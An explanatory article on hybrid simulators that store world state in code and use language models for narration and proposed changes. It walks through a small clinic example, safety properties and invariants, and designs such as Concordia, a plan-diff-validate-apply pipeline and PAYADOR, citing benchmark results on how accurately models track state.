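# Hybrid simulators that pair symbolic state with language-model narration, and what can be proved about them

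## What a hybrid simulator is and why it has two layers

A hybrid simulator is a simulated world in which ordinary computer code holds the state and the rules, while a language model supplies the characters' behaviour and the prose. People build them as games, as test grounds for AI agents and as small artificial societies for social research. The *symbolic layer* consists of the explicit variables that describe the world and the code that reads, checks and changes them. The *language-model layer* consists of all the calls to a language model, which interpret what participants write, choose actions, and generate the characters' dialogue and the narration.

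Each layer covers a weakness of the other. Code keeps an exact count of things but responds only to inputs its programmer planned for, while a language model can handle almost any sentence but loses track of things. The division also matters to anyone who wants guarantees about the simulated world, because we can prove theorems about a few pages of code but, so far, mostly can't about a large language model.

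### A clinic with ten doses

The vocabulary is easiest to learn on a very small world. Imagine a clinic with one nurse, one patient and a locked medicine cabinet. The *state* is the full list of facts that the code keeps about the world at a given moment, and here it has four entries:

- *s*, the doses in the cabinet (10 at the start)
- *g*, the doses given so far (0 at the start)
- *d*, the doses the patient has had today (0 at the start)
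- *k*, who holds the key: the nurse or the patient

That is all the clinic contains. It has no furniture, no weather and no record of whether the patient is in pain. A language model may mention these things, but then they exist only in the text.

An *operation* is a named change of state. It has a *precondition*, which is the test it must pass before the code applies it, and an *effect*, which holds afterwards. The clinic has three operations:

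| Operation | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| pass the key | none | *k* becomes the other person |
| dispense | *k* = nurse, *d* < 2 and *g* < 10 | *s* falls by 1; *g* and *d* rise by 1 |
| new day | none | *d* becomes 0 |

A language model plays both the nurse and the patient. It also writes the *narration*, the text that participants receive about the state. The *game master* is the component between the characters and the state. It receives attempted actions, determines what happens and sends participants their observations. The name comes from tabletop role-playing games, where a person does the job that a program does in simulation libraries such as Concordia.

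At the start of one example turn, the patient has had one dose today, so *s* = 9, *g* = 1 and *d* = 1, and the nurse has the key. The patient, played by a model, says the knee is bad again and asks for another tablet. The nurse, also played by a model, agrees. Another model call converts this exchange into an attempted operation, dispense. The code runs the three tests, which all pass, and sets *s* = 8, *g* = 2 and *d* = 2. The model then receives the new state and narrates what happens, starting with the nurse unlocking the cabinet.

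Ten minutes later the patient asks again, very persuasively, and the nurse gives in. This time *d* is 2, so the test fails and all four variables stay the same. The narration should describe a refusal, but nothing in the code stops the language model from writing that the nurse handed over a third tablet, even though the count would still be 2.

All three tests in dispense compare stored values. A designer might want a fourth test that checks whether the patient is really in pain. No variable records pain, so a language model would have to judge it each time. We call such a test a *model-judged condition*, and the clinic has none.

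### All code, or all language model

Games used symbolic state and language-model narration separately before anyone combined them. The classic text adventures of the 1980s have only the symbolic half. The player types a short command such as "take lamp", and the program looks up the words in a fixed vocabulary, tests the preconditions, changes the state and prints text that a human author wrote in advance. Infocom was the best-known maker, and its games can take a human player over 30 hours and hundreds of precise actions (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025, *TextQuests*). The program keeps track of objects, so a lamp on the cellar floor stays there until a command moves it. But if the player tries something the author did not foresee, such as bribing the troll with a sandwich, the program prints a message that it does not understand. In an Infocom version of the clinic, the patient could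 type "ask for dose" but could not talk about the knee.

AI Dungeon went to the other extreme. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) cites it as a game whose world exists purely in a language model's output, "with inconsistent results". The player can type anything and the story continues, but there is no symbolic state *s*. The model infers the number of doses in the cabinet from the story so far each time it writes the next line, so if a patient remarks that the cabinet looks full, the model may then treat it as full.

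A complete transcript records every change, but it doesn't reliably replace a stored state. Phan and colleagues had 2025 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, play 25 Infocom games with the full history in view. In *Zork I*, the models dropped a matchbook in the Atlantis Room but later misremembered leaving it in the Studio. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) calls the general failure *state drift*, in which a model acts on an outdated version of a fact even though the current version is in the text in front of it. Better retrieval does not fix this, because the model already has the text it needs.

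### How well language models compute the next state

So the case for a symbolic layer rests partly on the empirical claim that language models make too many mistakes when they compute the state themselves. How many they make depends on the model and even more on the simulated world.

Wang and colleagues made the first quantitative test in 2024. They took 31 small text games about science and common sense, and used each game's code to record its state before and after every action. GPT-4 then received a state, an action and usually the rules, and had to produce the next state. The test separated the direct result of an action (the tap turns on) from changes that then happen on their own (the cup in the sink fills). GPT-4 got at most 77.1% of the direct changes right and at most 49.7% of the automatic ones. When it had to predict both together, its best score on transitions where the state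 changed was 59.9%. Four of the researchers tried the task on the five games where GPT-4 did worst, and averaged 80%.

The researchers then pointed out that a 0.599 chance of getting each step right leaves less than a 1% chance of getting ten steps right in a row. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) generalizes the argument. If each step has a chance *p* of being valid, the chance that all *n* steps are valid is *pⁿ*. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later step repairs an earlier one, so it is only a rough guide.

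Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, gave four models newer than GPT-4 the rules of 35 games, including chess and checkers, in a formal logic language. They compared the models' answers with those of an exact simulator. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that were completely right.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
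|---|---|---|---|---|
| State after one move | 95.6 | 83.6 | 80.6 | 31.3 |
| All legal actions in a state | 83.9 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 14.1 |
| State after five given moves | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
| Five legal moves of the model's choice, and the resulting state | 65.3 | 46.9 | 34.7 | 9.6 |

The rise from 59.9% to 95.6% is a big improvement, even allowing for the different games, but accuracy still decays over several moves. If errors were independent, 95.6% accuracy per move would leave about 80% after five moves, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.4%. Some of that shortfall is trivial, because in one game the model identified the facts correctly but repeatedly misplaced the brackets.

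The mistakes unrelated to brackets are more interesting to simulator designers. Because of an oversight in the rules of one game, *farmers*, a player who buys one commodity loses any stock of a different kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro spotted the omission when asked directly, but during the simulation the Gemini models silently played as if the missing rules were there. The same mistake could happen in the clinic, where no operation refills the cabinet but a model with ordinary knowledge of clinics might well restock it overnight.

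Those four models all date from before 2026, and newer models have scored much lower on harder tests. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on software environments such as a fund-management system. Each model received the complete current state, the requested action and the action's source code. When the action changed nothing, the models got the resulting state right at least 99% of the time. When it changed something, they got the whole state right in 10% to 23% of cases, and in 19% to 25% with reasoning switched on.

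The number of simultaneous changes mattered a great deal. On a larger set of test cases, scores ran from 53% to 81% for one change and from 1% to 6% for five. (Dispense makes three changes, for which the range was 0% to 30%, but subtracting one from ten is a lot easier than tracing business software.)

Some of these failures are unfair to count against the models. Between 23% and 28% of the failures with three or more changes involved values such as clock times, which nobody could work out from the code alone. Most of the failures still count against the models, and some are hard to excuse. In one case, the state in the prompt listed a task as "in progress", but DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the task was already complete.

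Worse, the errors often don't show in the reply. For four of the seven models, the reply to the user was exactly right in at least half of the failures with three or more changes, even though the underlying state was wrong. In the clinic, a nurse would say all the correct things while the dose count was wrong.

The newest models in this group of tests are GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, gave them positions from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write secret orders that all take effect at once. Given every player's orders, GPT-6-Sol predicted the exact next board 40.5% of the time and GPT-6-Luna 29.1%. Moving every piece as ordered, as if no orders clashed, gives the exact board 51.1% of the time. GPT-6-Sol scored 96.3 out of 100 when graded piece by piece, so a typical wrong board has only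 a few pieces out of place. Both models ran at low reasoning effort and received neither the map nor a list of legal orders, so these figures are not the best they can do.

Training a model on the specific world helps a great deal. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 320,000 Diplomacy transitions, and it reached 93.8%. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports an earlier finding that such gains depend on how complex the environment is and how much of its behaviour the training data cover. This training is useful for worlds that have no rulebook. It is less useful to a designer who already has the rules as code, because running the code always gives the right answer and takes almost no compute.

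A model's predictions are more accurate when code keeps the state and supplies the true version at each step. After five steps on its own predictions, GPT-6-Sol's piece-by-piece score in Diplomacy was 83.4; with the true board at each step it was 96.4. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Agent*, found the same pattern with eight models, among them Qwen 3.8 Max, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models predicted how a simulated world would develop from an incomplete description of its rules, and were scored from 0 to 1 on the changes they got right. Without feedback, the score fell from 0.27 to 0.04 as they predicted further ahead. When the engine returned the true changes after every action, it fell only from 0.43 to 0.39, though 0.39 is still low and the tasks were not identical, since the models also chose actions in the feedback version.

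Another part of the same benchmark suggests that storing state is not enough. There the models turned a running story into operations on an engine that kept the state and checked that each change was well formed, but not whether it made sense at that point in the story. The models satisfied on average 68% of the causal requirements when they were given the objects and their capabilities, and 36% when they were given only a map. Some of that drop comes from the extra work of building the rest of the world. Even so, the code has to enforce preconditions as well as store state, because a cabinet that records every dose is of limited use if a patient can open it without a key.

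### Safety, liveness and invariants

Better models will lower these error rates, but a low error rate is not a guarantee. Giving a guarantee requires specifying exactly what it covers.

A *safety property* is a claim that some bad event never happens. An example is "The patient never gets a third dose in one day," which in the clinic's variables means that *d* never exceeds 2. (The code counts a day as the stretch between two new day operations, regardless of how the narration describes time.) A finite run is enough to refute a safety property. A list of operations that ends with *d* = 3 refutes this one, whatever operations come later.

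A *liveness property* is a claim that some good event eventually happens, such as the patient getting a dose. No finite run can refute it, because even after a thousand turns of small talk, the dose might come on the next turn. The clinic's code cannot guarantee the dose, because the dispense action is available but nothing makes the nurse attempt it, and the two characters could hand the key back and forth forever. Any proof that the dose arrives would have to assume something about how the language model behaves.

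An *invariant* is a statement that is true in every reachable state, meaning every state that permitted operations can produce from the start. In the clinic, *s* + *g* = 10 is an invariant because dispense subtracts one from *s* and adds one to *g*, and the other two operations change neither. With *s* and *g* each between 0 and 10, *d* between 0 and 2, and two possible key-holders, there are 726 conceivable states, of which only 60 are reachable.

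Many safety properties are invariants phrased differently. For example, "*d* never exceeds 2" means that *d* ≤ 2 is an invariant. Other safety properties concern a step rather than a state, such as "no dose leaves the cabinet while the patient holds the key". The clinic also has this property, because dispense tests *k*, but you can't check it from the four variables afterwards, since they don't record who held the key when a dose left.

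Some properties hold for less obvious reasons. No operation tests the cabinet count *s*, but it never goes below zero because *g* never exceeds 10 and *s* + *g* is always 10. An *inductive invariant*, a statement that every permitted operation preserves, makes this kind of reasoning rigorous.

The limit of two doses a day follows from the tests in dispense, so it holds whichever language model plays the nurse, and whether that model is careful or gullible. But the code alone doesn't prove the whole simulator safe, because the proof covers only the symbolic state. The patient can still read about a third tablet in the narration while *d* stands at 2.

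## Game masters that keep explicit state

In the clinic, code decides whether a dose leaves the cabinet. Some other game masters leave such decisions to a language model, and others let a model propose an outcome that code then checks. The method determines how far users can trust the stored state. Concordia, a simulation library from Google DeepMind, lets the designer choose the method separately for each part of the world. Plan-Diff-Validate-Apply, a newer pipeline for role-playing games, sends every change of state through the same checks.

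### One turn of Concordia

*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes the original Concordia of 2023 as having two parts, a model of the individual characters and a model of their environment, both of which ran on language models. The environment model, called the game master, runs the story and maintains the *grounded variables*, the quantities an experimenter wants to track exactly, such as money, items or votes.

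In *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, Dizaji (2024) used the Concordia library to simulate a small economy and wrote each step of a turn as a formula. Suppose the clinic runs on Concordia, and the patient, who has had two doses today, wants a third.

The patient acts first. Code gathers the patient's memories and current circumstances into a prompt, and the model generates answers to three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? The result is an attempted action described in ordinary English, such as "I tell the nurse I can't sleep and hold out my hand for another tablet."

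The game master then writes an *event statement*, a short text that records what came of the attempt:

*e* ~ *p*( · | *f*(*z*, *a*))

Here *a* is the attempt, and *z* is everything the game master's components currently output about the world, including the dose counts, written as text. The function *f* is ordinary code that formats both into a prompt, *p* is the language model, and ~ means that *e* is a sample from the model's output. The model therefore determines what happens, and code controls only the prompt. The formula does not test whether *d* < 2. The prompt may well state the two-dose limit, and a good model will usually follow it, but the limit is now a model-judged condition.

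The grounded variables change only after this. The game master adds the event statement to its memory, and each component updates itself. By default, the update is another sample from the language model, based on the memory and the other components' outputs. A component can also run on ordinary code, such as a finite-state machine or a set of differential equations, so a designer can use an existing model of, say, a market.

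Finally, the game master determines which characters witnessed the event, and the model uses the updated components to write an observation for each of those characters only.

Concordia's inventory component mixes the two kinds of decision. Python stores the amounts and does the addition, but the language model determines what to add. After each event, the component sends the model a series of questions about whether anyone gained or lost a listed item, who did, and how much. If the nurse hands over one tablet and the model's answers omit it, the count will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

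A game master enforces limits only if a designer builds in the checks. Dizaji describes the game master as checking that grounded variables stay valid and telling agents when an attempted action contradicts them. In an economic simulation, it would "perhaps" stop people from paying more than they have.

Even a coded limit on the count can be applied too late, because the event statement is already in memory when the inventory component runs. Suppose the code prevents *d* from exceeding 2, but the model has written that the nurse handed over a third tablet. The game master now has a memory of three doses and a count of two, and both go into the prompt for the next turn. To get the clinic's original guarantee, the designer has to run the test before the model writes the event statement, then give the model the result to narrate.

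In Dizaji's economy, a single purpose-built component tracked six characters as they traded wood, stone and iron, built three types of house, sold each other building skills, paid taxes and voted on how to invest them. Dizaji ran each of six configurations once, for ten episodes, and noted one hallucination in the summaries of the final results. That is encouraging, but it doesn't give an error rate, because Dizaji did not compare the tracked amounts with the story turn by turn.

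Some tools use the term "grounded variable" much more loosely. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) presents a web application that lets researchers set up Concordia simulations without writing code. Its grounded variables include morale and budget. According to the university's documentation, the application can reconstruct the history of these variables after a run by having a model read the logs and infer their values. Values reconstructed this way can describe the run, but they cannot block anything during it because they are inferred only afterward.

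The application's action lists have a similar weakness. A user can list the actions available to the characters, with conditions such as "only after round 3". The application places these conditions in the simulation's opening text, so they reach the model as instructions, even though they look like preconditions.

### A game master assembled from parts

The first Concordia treated the game master as a special kind of agent. Since version 2.0, "game masters are now entities", according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0*. An *entity* is a named container, and a *component* is a reusable module that gives the entity one aspect, such as a memory, a plan or an inventory. The nurse, the patient and the game master are all entities, and they differ only in their components. The pattern comes from commercial video game engines such as Unity.

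A separate program, the *engine*, runs the simulation by calling two functions on the entities, *observe* and *act*. When the engine calls *act*, most of an entity's components contribute context, such as a summary of recent events or the contents of the cabinet. One component, the acting component, combines these contributions and returns a single action. The other components can then react to that action, for example by updating a count.

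Components can combine Python code and model calls in any proportion. Vezhnevets and colleagues write that a designer can let the game master follow whatever its model comes up with, hold it close to hard-coded guardrails, or choose something in between. Designers can also swap one component for another without rewriting the rest. Because of this flexibility, we learn almost nothing about which layer enforces a simulation's rules from knowing that it runs on Concordia. We would have to read the components, which can be a lot of work. The United Nations University puts the library's standard examples with two to four agents at 1,100 to 1,300 lines of Python, and some research scenarios at more than 7,000.

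Much can depend on a single component, such as the clock. Version 2.0 made clocks optional, and the United Nations University's application offers several kinds. With a fixed clock, code advances time by a set number of minutes at each step. With a generative clock, a language model manages the passage of time. The clinic resets *d* to 0 each day, so with a generative clock, a patient who keeps remarking on how late it is might lead the model to start the next day early and get a third dose an hour after the second, even though the code would correctly show that *d* never exceeded 2.

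Some bugs also depend on the engine. Concordia has a sequential engine, in which characters take turns, a simultaneous one, in which they all act within the same time step, and an asynchronous one for settings such as social media. Suppose that in a single step of the simultaneous engine, the nurse tries to dispense a dose while another character takes the key and gives it to the patient. If a component tests both attempts against the old state and then applies the key transfer first, a dose leaves the cabinet while the patient holds the key. Each test is correct on its own, but the component runs both before applying either change. This bug would not show up with the sequential engine.

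### Plan, diff, validate, apply

In *Orchestrated Reality*, Huang, Li and Fang (2026) start from a weakness seen in AI Dungeon, where any sentence the narrator writes can change the world. They propose a game master, the "world-agent", and only it can write to the state. Other agents must submit their proposed changes to it.

The state is a tree of files in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled values. A town's file holds its name, entrances, weapons law and alert level. Another file holds the player's location and the time of day. Quests, relationships and the current storyline also have files.

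A turn has four steps, which Huang and colleagues illustrate with a player walking into a tavern:

1. *Plan.* The system selects the part of the state that bears on the player's input. Here it reads the player's position, the town square, and fetches two nearby characters, a barkeep and a guard.
2. *Diff.* A single model call returns both the prose for the player and a structured list of proposed changes. The prose describes a heavy oak door, the smell of ale and woodsmoke, and Milo the barkeep looking up from a glass. The list has one entry, which sets the player's position to the Rusty Anchor tavern.
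3. *Validate.* Each proposed change must pass three checks.
4. *Apply.* The system writes the valid changes to the files and adds the turn to a log.

A proposed change *δ* names a place in the tree, an operation such as "set", and a value. The condition for accepting it is:

Valid(*δ*) = SchemaOK(*δ*) ∧ PermOK(*δ*, *c*) ∧ RuleOK(*δ*, *R*)

The sign ∧ means "and". SchemaOK tests whether the change has the right form, for example that a dose count is a number. PermOK tests whether the change lies within *c*, the list of everything the proposing actor may write to. RuleOK tests the change against the game's rules, *R*. In the tavern example, the new position is a valid value, players may change their own position, and a public tavern admits anyone without a skill check, so the move is allowed.

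Code can compute the first two checks, and also the third if every rule compares stored values, as the clinic's tests do. But the system includes sub-agents that referee rules and combat. If one of them uses a language model to decide whether a rule applies, that rule is a model-judged condition like the ones in Concordia.

After applying the changes, the system computes a hash of the new state, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the files. The log stores each turn's changes with the hashes from before and after, so a developer can replay the changes from the beginning to recover any earlier state. This makes errors much easier to trace, but a hash doesn't show whether a value such as a dose count is correct. Unlike replaying the changes, re-running the game may produce a different result, because the model may answer differently the second time. An exact re-run would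 need a recording of every model call.

At each turn, the pipeline also gives the model the current records of the player, the scene and the active characters, plus a limited number of other relevant records. Similarly, models in the Diplomacy tests stayed accurate when code supplied the true board at each step.

### What can pass the checks

The checks apply to each change separately, and that can cause trouble when several changes belong together. Huang and colleagues define the next state as

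*S*ₜ₊₁ = Apply(*S*ₜ, {*δ* : Valid(*δ*)})

which, taken literally, applies the changes that pass and drops the ones that fail. Now put the clinic into this pipeline, with *s* = 8, *g* = 2 and *d* = 2. The patient is persuasive, and the model proposes a third dose as three changes: *s* becomes 7, *g* becomes 3 and *d* becomes 3. A rule that *d* may not exceed 2 blocks the last change. The other two pass, unless some further rule ties them to it. The cabinet is now one tablet lighter and the day's count doesn't include that tablet.

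Both of the clinic's invariants still hold, since *s* + *g* is still 10 and *d* is still 2, but the patient has had three doses. The pipeline commits the valid changes atomically, meaning that either all of them take effect or none do. That protects the files if the program crashes halfway through, but it doesn't help when validation has already removed one change. The designer could make the pipeline reject the whole set if any part fails. The clinic's own design avoids the problem by letting the model name only the operation, dispense, and having code work out the three changes.

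The permission check may also have a gap. In the tavern example, the model's reply includes a field stating which actor is making the change. If PermOK relies on that field, a model that confuses the actors could label the patient's change as the nurse's, and the check would apply the nurse's permissions. The check works only if code identifies the actor without relying on the model's reply.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cannot cover every change. A rule blocks only what its author thought to forbid, whereas permissions block anything not explicitly allowed. If the nurse has permission to change the cabinet count and the clinic's designer forgot to forbid restocking, the simulator would accept an overnight refill as valid.

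### The evidence for the pipeline

Huang and colleagues present this as work in progress, and the evidence is limited. About five people tried the system informally over three months. The researchers then searched its logs and stories for episodes that illustrated its mechanisms, and found 15. Nine concern several agents sharing the work of a turn, five concern memory, and one concerns the flow of validated changes. In one of the memory episodes, a named entity reappeared sixteen turns after it was introduced because the system had put its record back into the prompt.

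These incidents show that the mechanisms run in a real game, but they don't show how reliable the mechanisms are, because the researchers picked them as illustrations and did not report how many proposed changes the checks rejected or how many bad ones got through. Only one incident involves the validation step, which matters most for any guarantee.

Huang and colleagues also compared a language model alone, the same model with the JSON state in its prompt, and the full system in a small test. The test used single runs on one to three scenes, with a few turns each and a language model as judge. The judge's scores varied too much to reveal any difference between the systems, and the scoring did not distinguish remembering a fact from merely not contradicting it. The researchers therefore report no effect size, which seems right.

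They plan a larger study in which each player has three 20-minute sessions with a plain chat model and three with the full system. It will mainly measure how players experience the game, which is sensible for a game, but players could enjoy a world whose records are wrong. The comparison also won't separate the effect of validation from the effects of the memory and the extra agents.

The most instructive failure in the paper occurred during a 24-turn session, when a character's missing finger moved back and forth between the left and right hand. No field in the state recorded which hand it was, so the pipeline had nothing to check and the model made up the answer each time. Adding a field would fix this error, but there is no limit to the details a narrator might mention. Huang and colleagues also suggest checking the narration for consistency, which would require something that can read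 prose, most likely another language model.

The problem extends to facts that the system tracks because, as the researchers acknowledge, nothing validates the prose. The model writes the story and the proposed changes in the same call, before any check runs. If the Rusty Anchor were closed, the rules could keep the player's position in the town square while the prose described the warmth inside. The system does narrate at least some rejections, and testers' reactions led the researchers to suspect that narrating them makes a world feel more consequential. But none of the four steps checks that the final text matches the committed state, so, as in the clinic, a safety claim about that state does not cover what the player reads.

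### What a mistake can change in each design

The two designs differ most in where a mistake ends up. In the table, the Concordia game master uses the standard inventory component, with no extra test before the event statement.

| Mistake | Concordia | Plan-Diff-Validate-Apply |
|---|---|---|
| The model describes a forbidden third dose | The event enters the game master's memory, and the counts may follow | The player reads it, but the counts change only if the proposed changes pass |
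| The model gets an amount wrong | The wrong amount goes into the inventory, within any coded limits | The wrong amount goes into the state if the schema, permissions and rules allow it |
| The model omits a change | The count stays out of date | The count stays out of date unless a rule requires the change |
| The code of a check has a bug | Errors start in one component and can spread to others that read its output | Errors can reach any file that the faulty check was protecting |

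In Concordia, the model's description of an event is part of the state, because the game master stores it and uses it to decide later events. A false sentence therefore does lasting damage even when the numbers stay right. In the pipeline, a false sentence changes the stored world only if the model also proposes a matching change and that change passes. (It can still come back indirectly, if the player believes the story and acts on it.)

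The pipeline runs its checks in one place, so a bug in a single permission test could expose the whole tree of files. Still, one shared set of checks is easier to inspect than a dozen components with their own update rules, and the log can be used to find the turn where the error entered. In Concordia, some bugs stay within a single component, but others can spread because components read each other's output.

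To combine the two, a designer could build the pipeline's checks as a Concordia component and run them before the game master writes its event statement. For the clinic, that component would need only the three tests in dispense and the code that changes *s*, *g* and *d* together. The model's narration could still be wrong about the third dose, but it could not make the cabinet release it.

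## Text-game engines in which a language model proposes the state change

A text game has to turn whatever the player types into a change in its stored world. The classic games looked the words up in a fixed list of commands, and AI Dungeon let a model continue the story with no stored world. Engines between these extremes keep the state in code but use a language model to connect it to free text. They differ in how much the model may change. In the strictest design, the model only narrates outcomes the code has already computed, and in the loosest it writes new rules during play. Giving the model more power lets players do things the designer never planned for, but the code can then guarantee less about the result.

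### A model that only writes the dialogue

Treanor, Samuel and Nelson (2025), in *Slice of Life*, describe a game set in a pizzeria. The player controls one character at a time and tries to bring about social situations, such as an employee having high respect for the manager. The state contains numbers from 0 to 10 for friendship, attraction and respect, along with traits and relationships. Each turn of a conversation has five steps:

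1. Code lists the actions open to the speaker. Each has one of four intents: to be kind, to be rude, to flirt or to impress.
2. Code scores the actions with fewer than 200 social rules. Being family, for example, takes 3 points off the urge to be rude.
3. Code picks the action with the highest score, unless the player controls the speaker and chooses another.
4. Code applies the action's effects, such as lowering a friendship by 1.
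5. Code puts the relevant facts, the intent and the reasons for it into a prompt, and the model returns one line of dialogue.

The dialogue never changes the state, so a bad line cannot affect the player's progress, though it can mislead the player. Treanor and colleagues ran the same five-line conversation with three prompts. In each version, the code had a character, Claire, rudely brush off an admirer, Simon. With a minimal prompt, the model had Claire say it was really good to see Simon again. With the full social facts in the prompt, Claire was rude as intended and the model invented nothing. When the researchers added instructions about style, Claire mentioned that it was Tuesday and Simon praised the weather, but the game has no weekdays or weather. One conversation per prompt is only an illustration, but it shows that the text can hide what happened and can also invent details.

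Some of the model's text carries over between conversations because the model also summarizes past conversations for use in later prompts. In the researchers' published sample prompt, Edward challenges Simon to a game of Donkey Kong, but Keith accepts. A mix-up like that could keep reappearing in the dialogue for a long time, but it could not change anyone's friendship score.

The drawback of this safety is that players can only choose from menus. A patient in a *Slice of Life* version of the clinic could ask for a tablet kindly or rudely, but couldn't try anything the designer had left off the list.

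### A model that picks from a fixed list of changes

Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2024), in *PAYADOR*, let the player type anything. Nobody can program every action a player might think of, but the results of those actions fall into a few kinds. A player might unlock a door, smash the lock or persuade someone to open it, and in each case a blocked passage becomes open. PAYADOR therefore has the model predict the results without first matching the sentence to a programmed action. A turn works like this:

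1. Code describes the part of the world that the player can see or reach in simple sentences.
2. The player types an action.
3. Code combines the description, the player's text, instructions and worked examples into a prompt.
4. The model fills in a form with three entries: which objects moved, which blocked passages are now open, and where the player is now.
5. Code checks the entries against the stored world and applies those that pass.

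One test of PAYADOR comes from AI Dungeon, where a player reached for a bazooka, was told there wasn't one, insisted, and then found it in a bag. In PAYADOR, the player claimed to put down a bazooka, and the model proposed moving it to the floor. The code found no bazooka in the inventory, so it changed nothing. The narration still described the bazooka falling to the floor, but the next prompt started from the stored world, which contained no bazooka.

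In another test, the player walked into a locked kitchen without a key. The model proposed the move, and the code applied it. The model's instructions included a rule that players must unblock a passage before using it, but the code did not require a key.

*IF:CARGO* (2026), a puzzle game about programming robots, gives the model an even narrower job. The player writes an if-then rule in ordinary English, and the model translates it into a fixed format with a condition, an action and a target. The engine checks that the rule uses mechanics that exist in the game, then runs it without the model. A mistranslation can make a robot take the wrong action, but only an action that robots in the game can already perform.

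### Eight players, a turtle and a riddle

Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026), in *World-State Transformations for Neuro-symbolic Interactive Storytelling*, tested an improved version of PAYADOR with eight players. It permits three kinds of change, called *transformations*: moving an item, unblocking a location and moving the player. Each has its own consistency checks in code. Four people played two short scenarios in English and four played them in Spanish. In each language, two played with Gemini 1.5 Flash and two with Llama 3 70B.

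In the first scenario, a girl called Emma has to find her turtle in the garden and take it to the kitchen. The garden is locked, but her mother has the key, and a heavy hammer is lying about. In the second, a gaucho called Venancio has to free a prisoner. He must put out a wall of fire by magically summoning a giant wave, then solve a riddle to open the cell.

All eight players finished both scenarios. The researchers then went through every turn by hand and counted the errors:

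| Type of error | Turtle scenario | Prisoner scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Model: moving an item | 15 | 1 |
| Model: moving the player | 2 | 5 |
| Model: unblocking a location | 1 | 6 |
| Engine: changes applied in the wrong order | 7 | 0 |
| Engine: no memory of earlier turns | 1 | 0 |

The 15 item errors in the turtle scenario, half of the 30 errors attributed to the models, all have the same cause. In the world description, Emma calls the turtle Hojita, so players wrote inputs like "I place Hojita in the kitchen". The model sometimes copied the nickname into its proposal, and the code rejected it because no object had that name. Góngora and colleagues count these as model errors, which is fair because the model was supposed to use the stored name. But the proposals matched what the players meant, so the code blocked changes that should have happened.

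The ordering errors also made reasonable requests go wrong. The engine always moves items first, then unblocks locations, then moves the player. But if a player wants to walk to the kitchen and put the turtle down there, the player has to move before the turtle does.

The riddle caused the most serious errors. Two players, one on each model, answered it wrongly. Both times the model proposed opening the cell, even though the correct answer was in its prompt, and the code opened the cell. Everyone finished, but that is weak evidence that the rules held, since these two players finished partly because a rule failed.

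The models were also sometimes too strict. When one player tried to summon the wave by playing Venancio's guitar, the model did not propose putting out the fire. A different player avoided the lock on Emma's garden by entering through a window that the world description happened to mention. Góngora and colleagues cite the window as an example of the creativity that transformations encourage, which is reasonable for a game, but it is a breach for a designer who needs the garden to stay locked. The study had no comparison group playing a classic text game or a pure language-model game, so it can show that transformations allow creativity but not that they make players more creative.

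### Worlds that the model builds and code inspects

In those two scenarios, people wrote the world by hand. Vaucher, Silveira and colleagues (2026), in *IVIE*, kept PAYADOR's way of playing but had a model generate the world too. Generation takes four stages:

1. *Adventure core.* The model invents a theme, a main character and an objective, such as delivering a scroll to a librarian.
2. *World structure.* The model names the places, characters and items that the objective needs, and has to say why each one matters to it.
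3. *World materialization.* The model adds descriptions, positions and passages. Code then follows the passages outward from the starting point to confirm that the player can reach every location (a depth-first search), and checks that the objective is achievable. If the player has to fetch an item, for example, the item must be reachable and possible to pick up.
4. *Challenges.* The model adds puzzles, hints and blocked passages, and code repeats both checks.

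Code repairs small faults, such as a passage that works in only one direction. For serious faults, such as an unreachable location, the model receives an explanation of what went wrong and regenerates the stage. After three failed attempts, generation stops.

Eight testers each played two generated worlds, one that the model invented freely and one based on the tester's favourite film. Each world was meant to have four locations, four items, two characters and one puzzle. Half the testers used Gemini 2.0 Flash and half used GPT-4o-mini. The testers completed the objective in all 8 freely invented worlds and in 4 of the 8 film-based ones.

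Two of the four failures occurred in worlds that were impossible to finish because a required item had no location. A third session ended early when the testers' free quota of model calls ran out. In the fourth, the player correctly and repeatedly asked a character for an item, but the model never proposed handing it over.

The two impossible worlds are the most worrying, because Vaucher and colleagues say validation should reject worlds where a required item has no position, yet both passed every stage. The solvability check evidently missed a case. The connectivity check worked in all 16 worlds, and no player got stranded. Vaucher and colleagues suggest that film themes may produce more complex worlds, which expose such gaps more often. That may be right, but the difference between the modes is weak evidence for it, because each mode had only eight worlds and one failure was due to a quota.

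The solvability check can show that a route to the objective exists, but the player can complete that route only if the model proposes the right change at each step. The model didn't do so for the player whose item never changed hands, even though that world was solvable.

In 3 of the 16 worlds, the model let players past a puzzle when they typed something like "I solve the puzzle" with a wrong answer or no answer. The model had the same weakness with the riddle, although there the player gave an answer.

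### A model that computes the outcome

In PAYADOR, the model chooses which change happens, but the change itself is simple: an item is in one place or another. Combat needs numbers. In *An Initial Design for Generative Game Mechanics via LLM Function Emulation* (2026), Spendlove and Kline replace the combat function of a dungeon game with calls to Llama 3.3 70B. Walking and equipping items still run on ordinary code. When the player's knight walks into an enemy, the following happens:

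1. Code fills a template with the name and description of each fighter, and whether each is healthy, wounded or maimed.
2. The model writes a few sentences describing the clash and ends with two words from a fixed scale, one for the damage the knight deals and one for the damage the knight receives. The scale runs from none through low, medium and high to fatal.
3. Code converts each word into a percentage of the injured fighter's health and subtracts it.
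4. A second model call reads the description and counts any reinforcements that the enemy has summoned.
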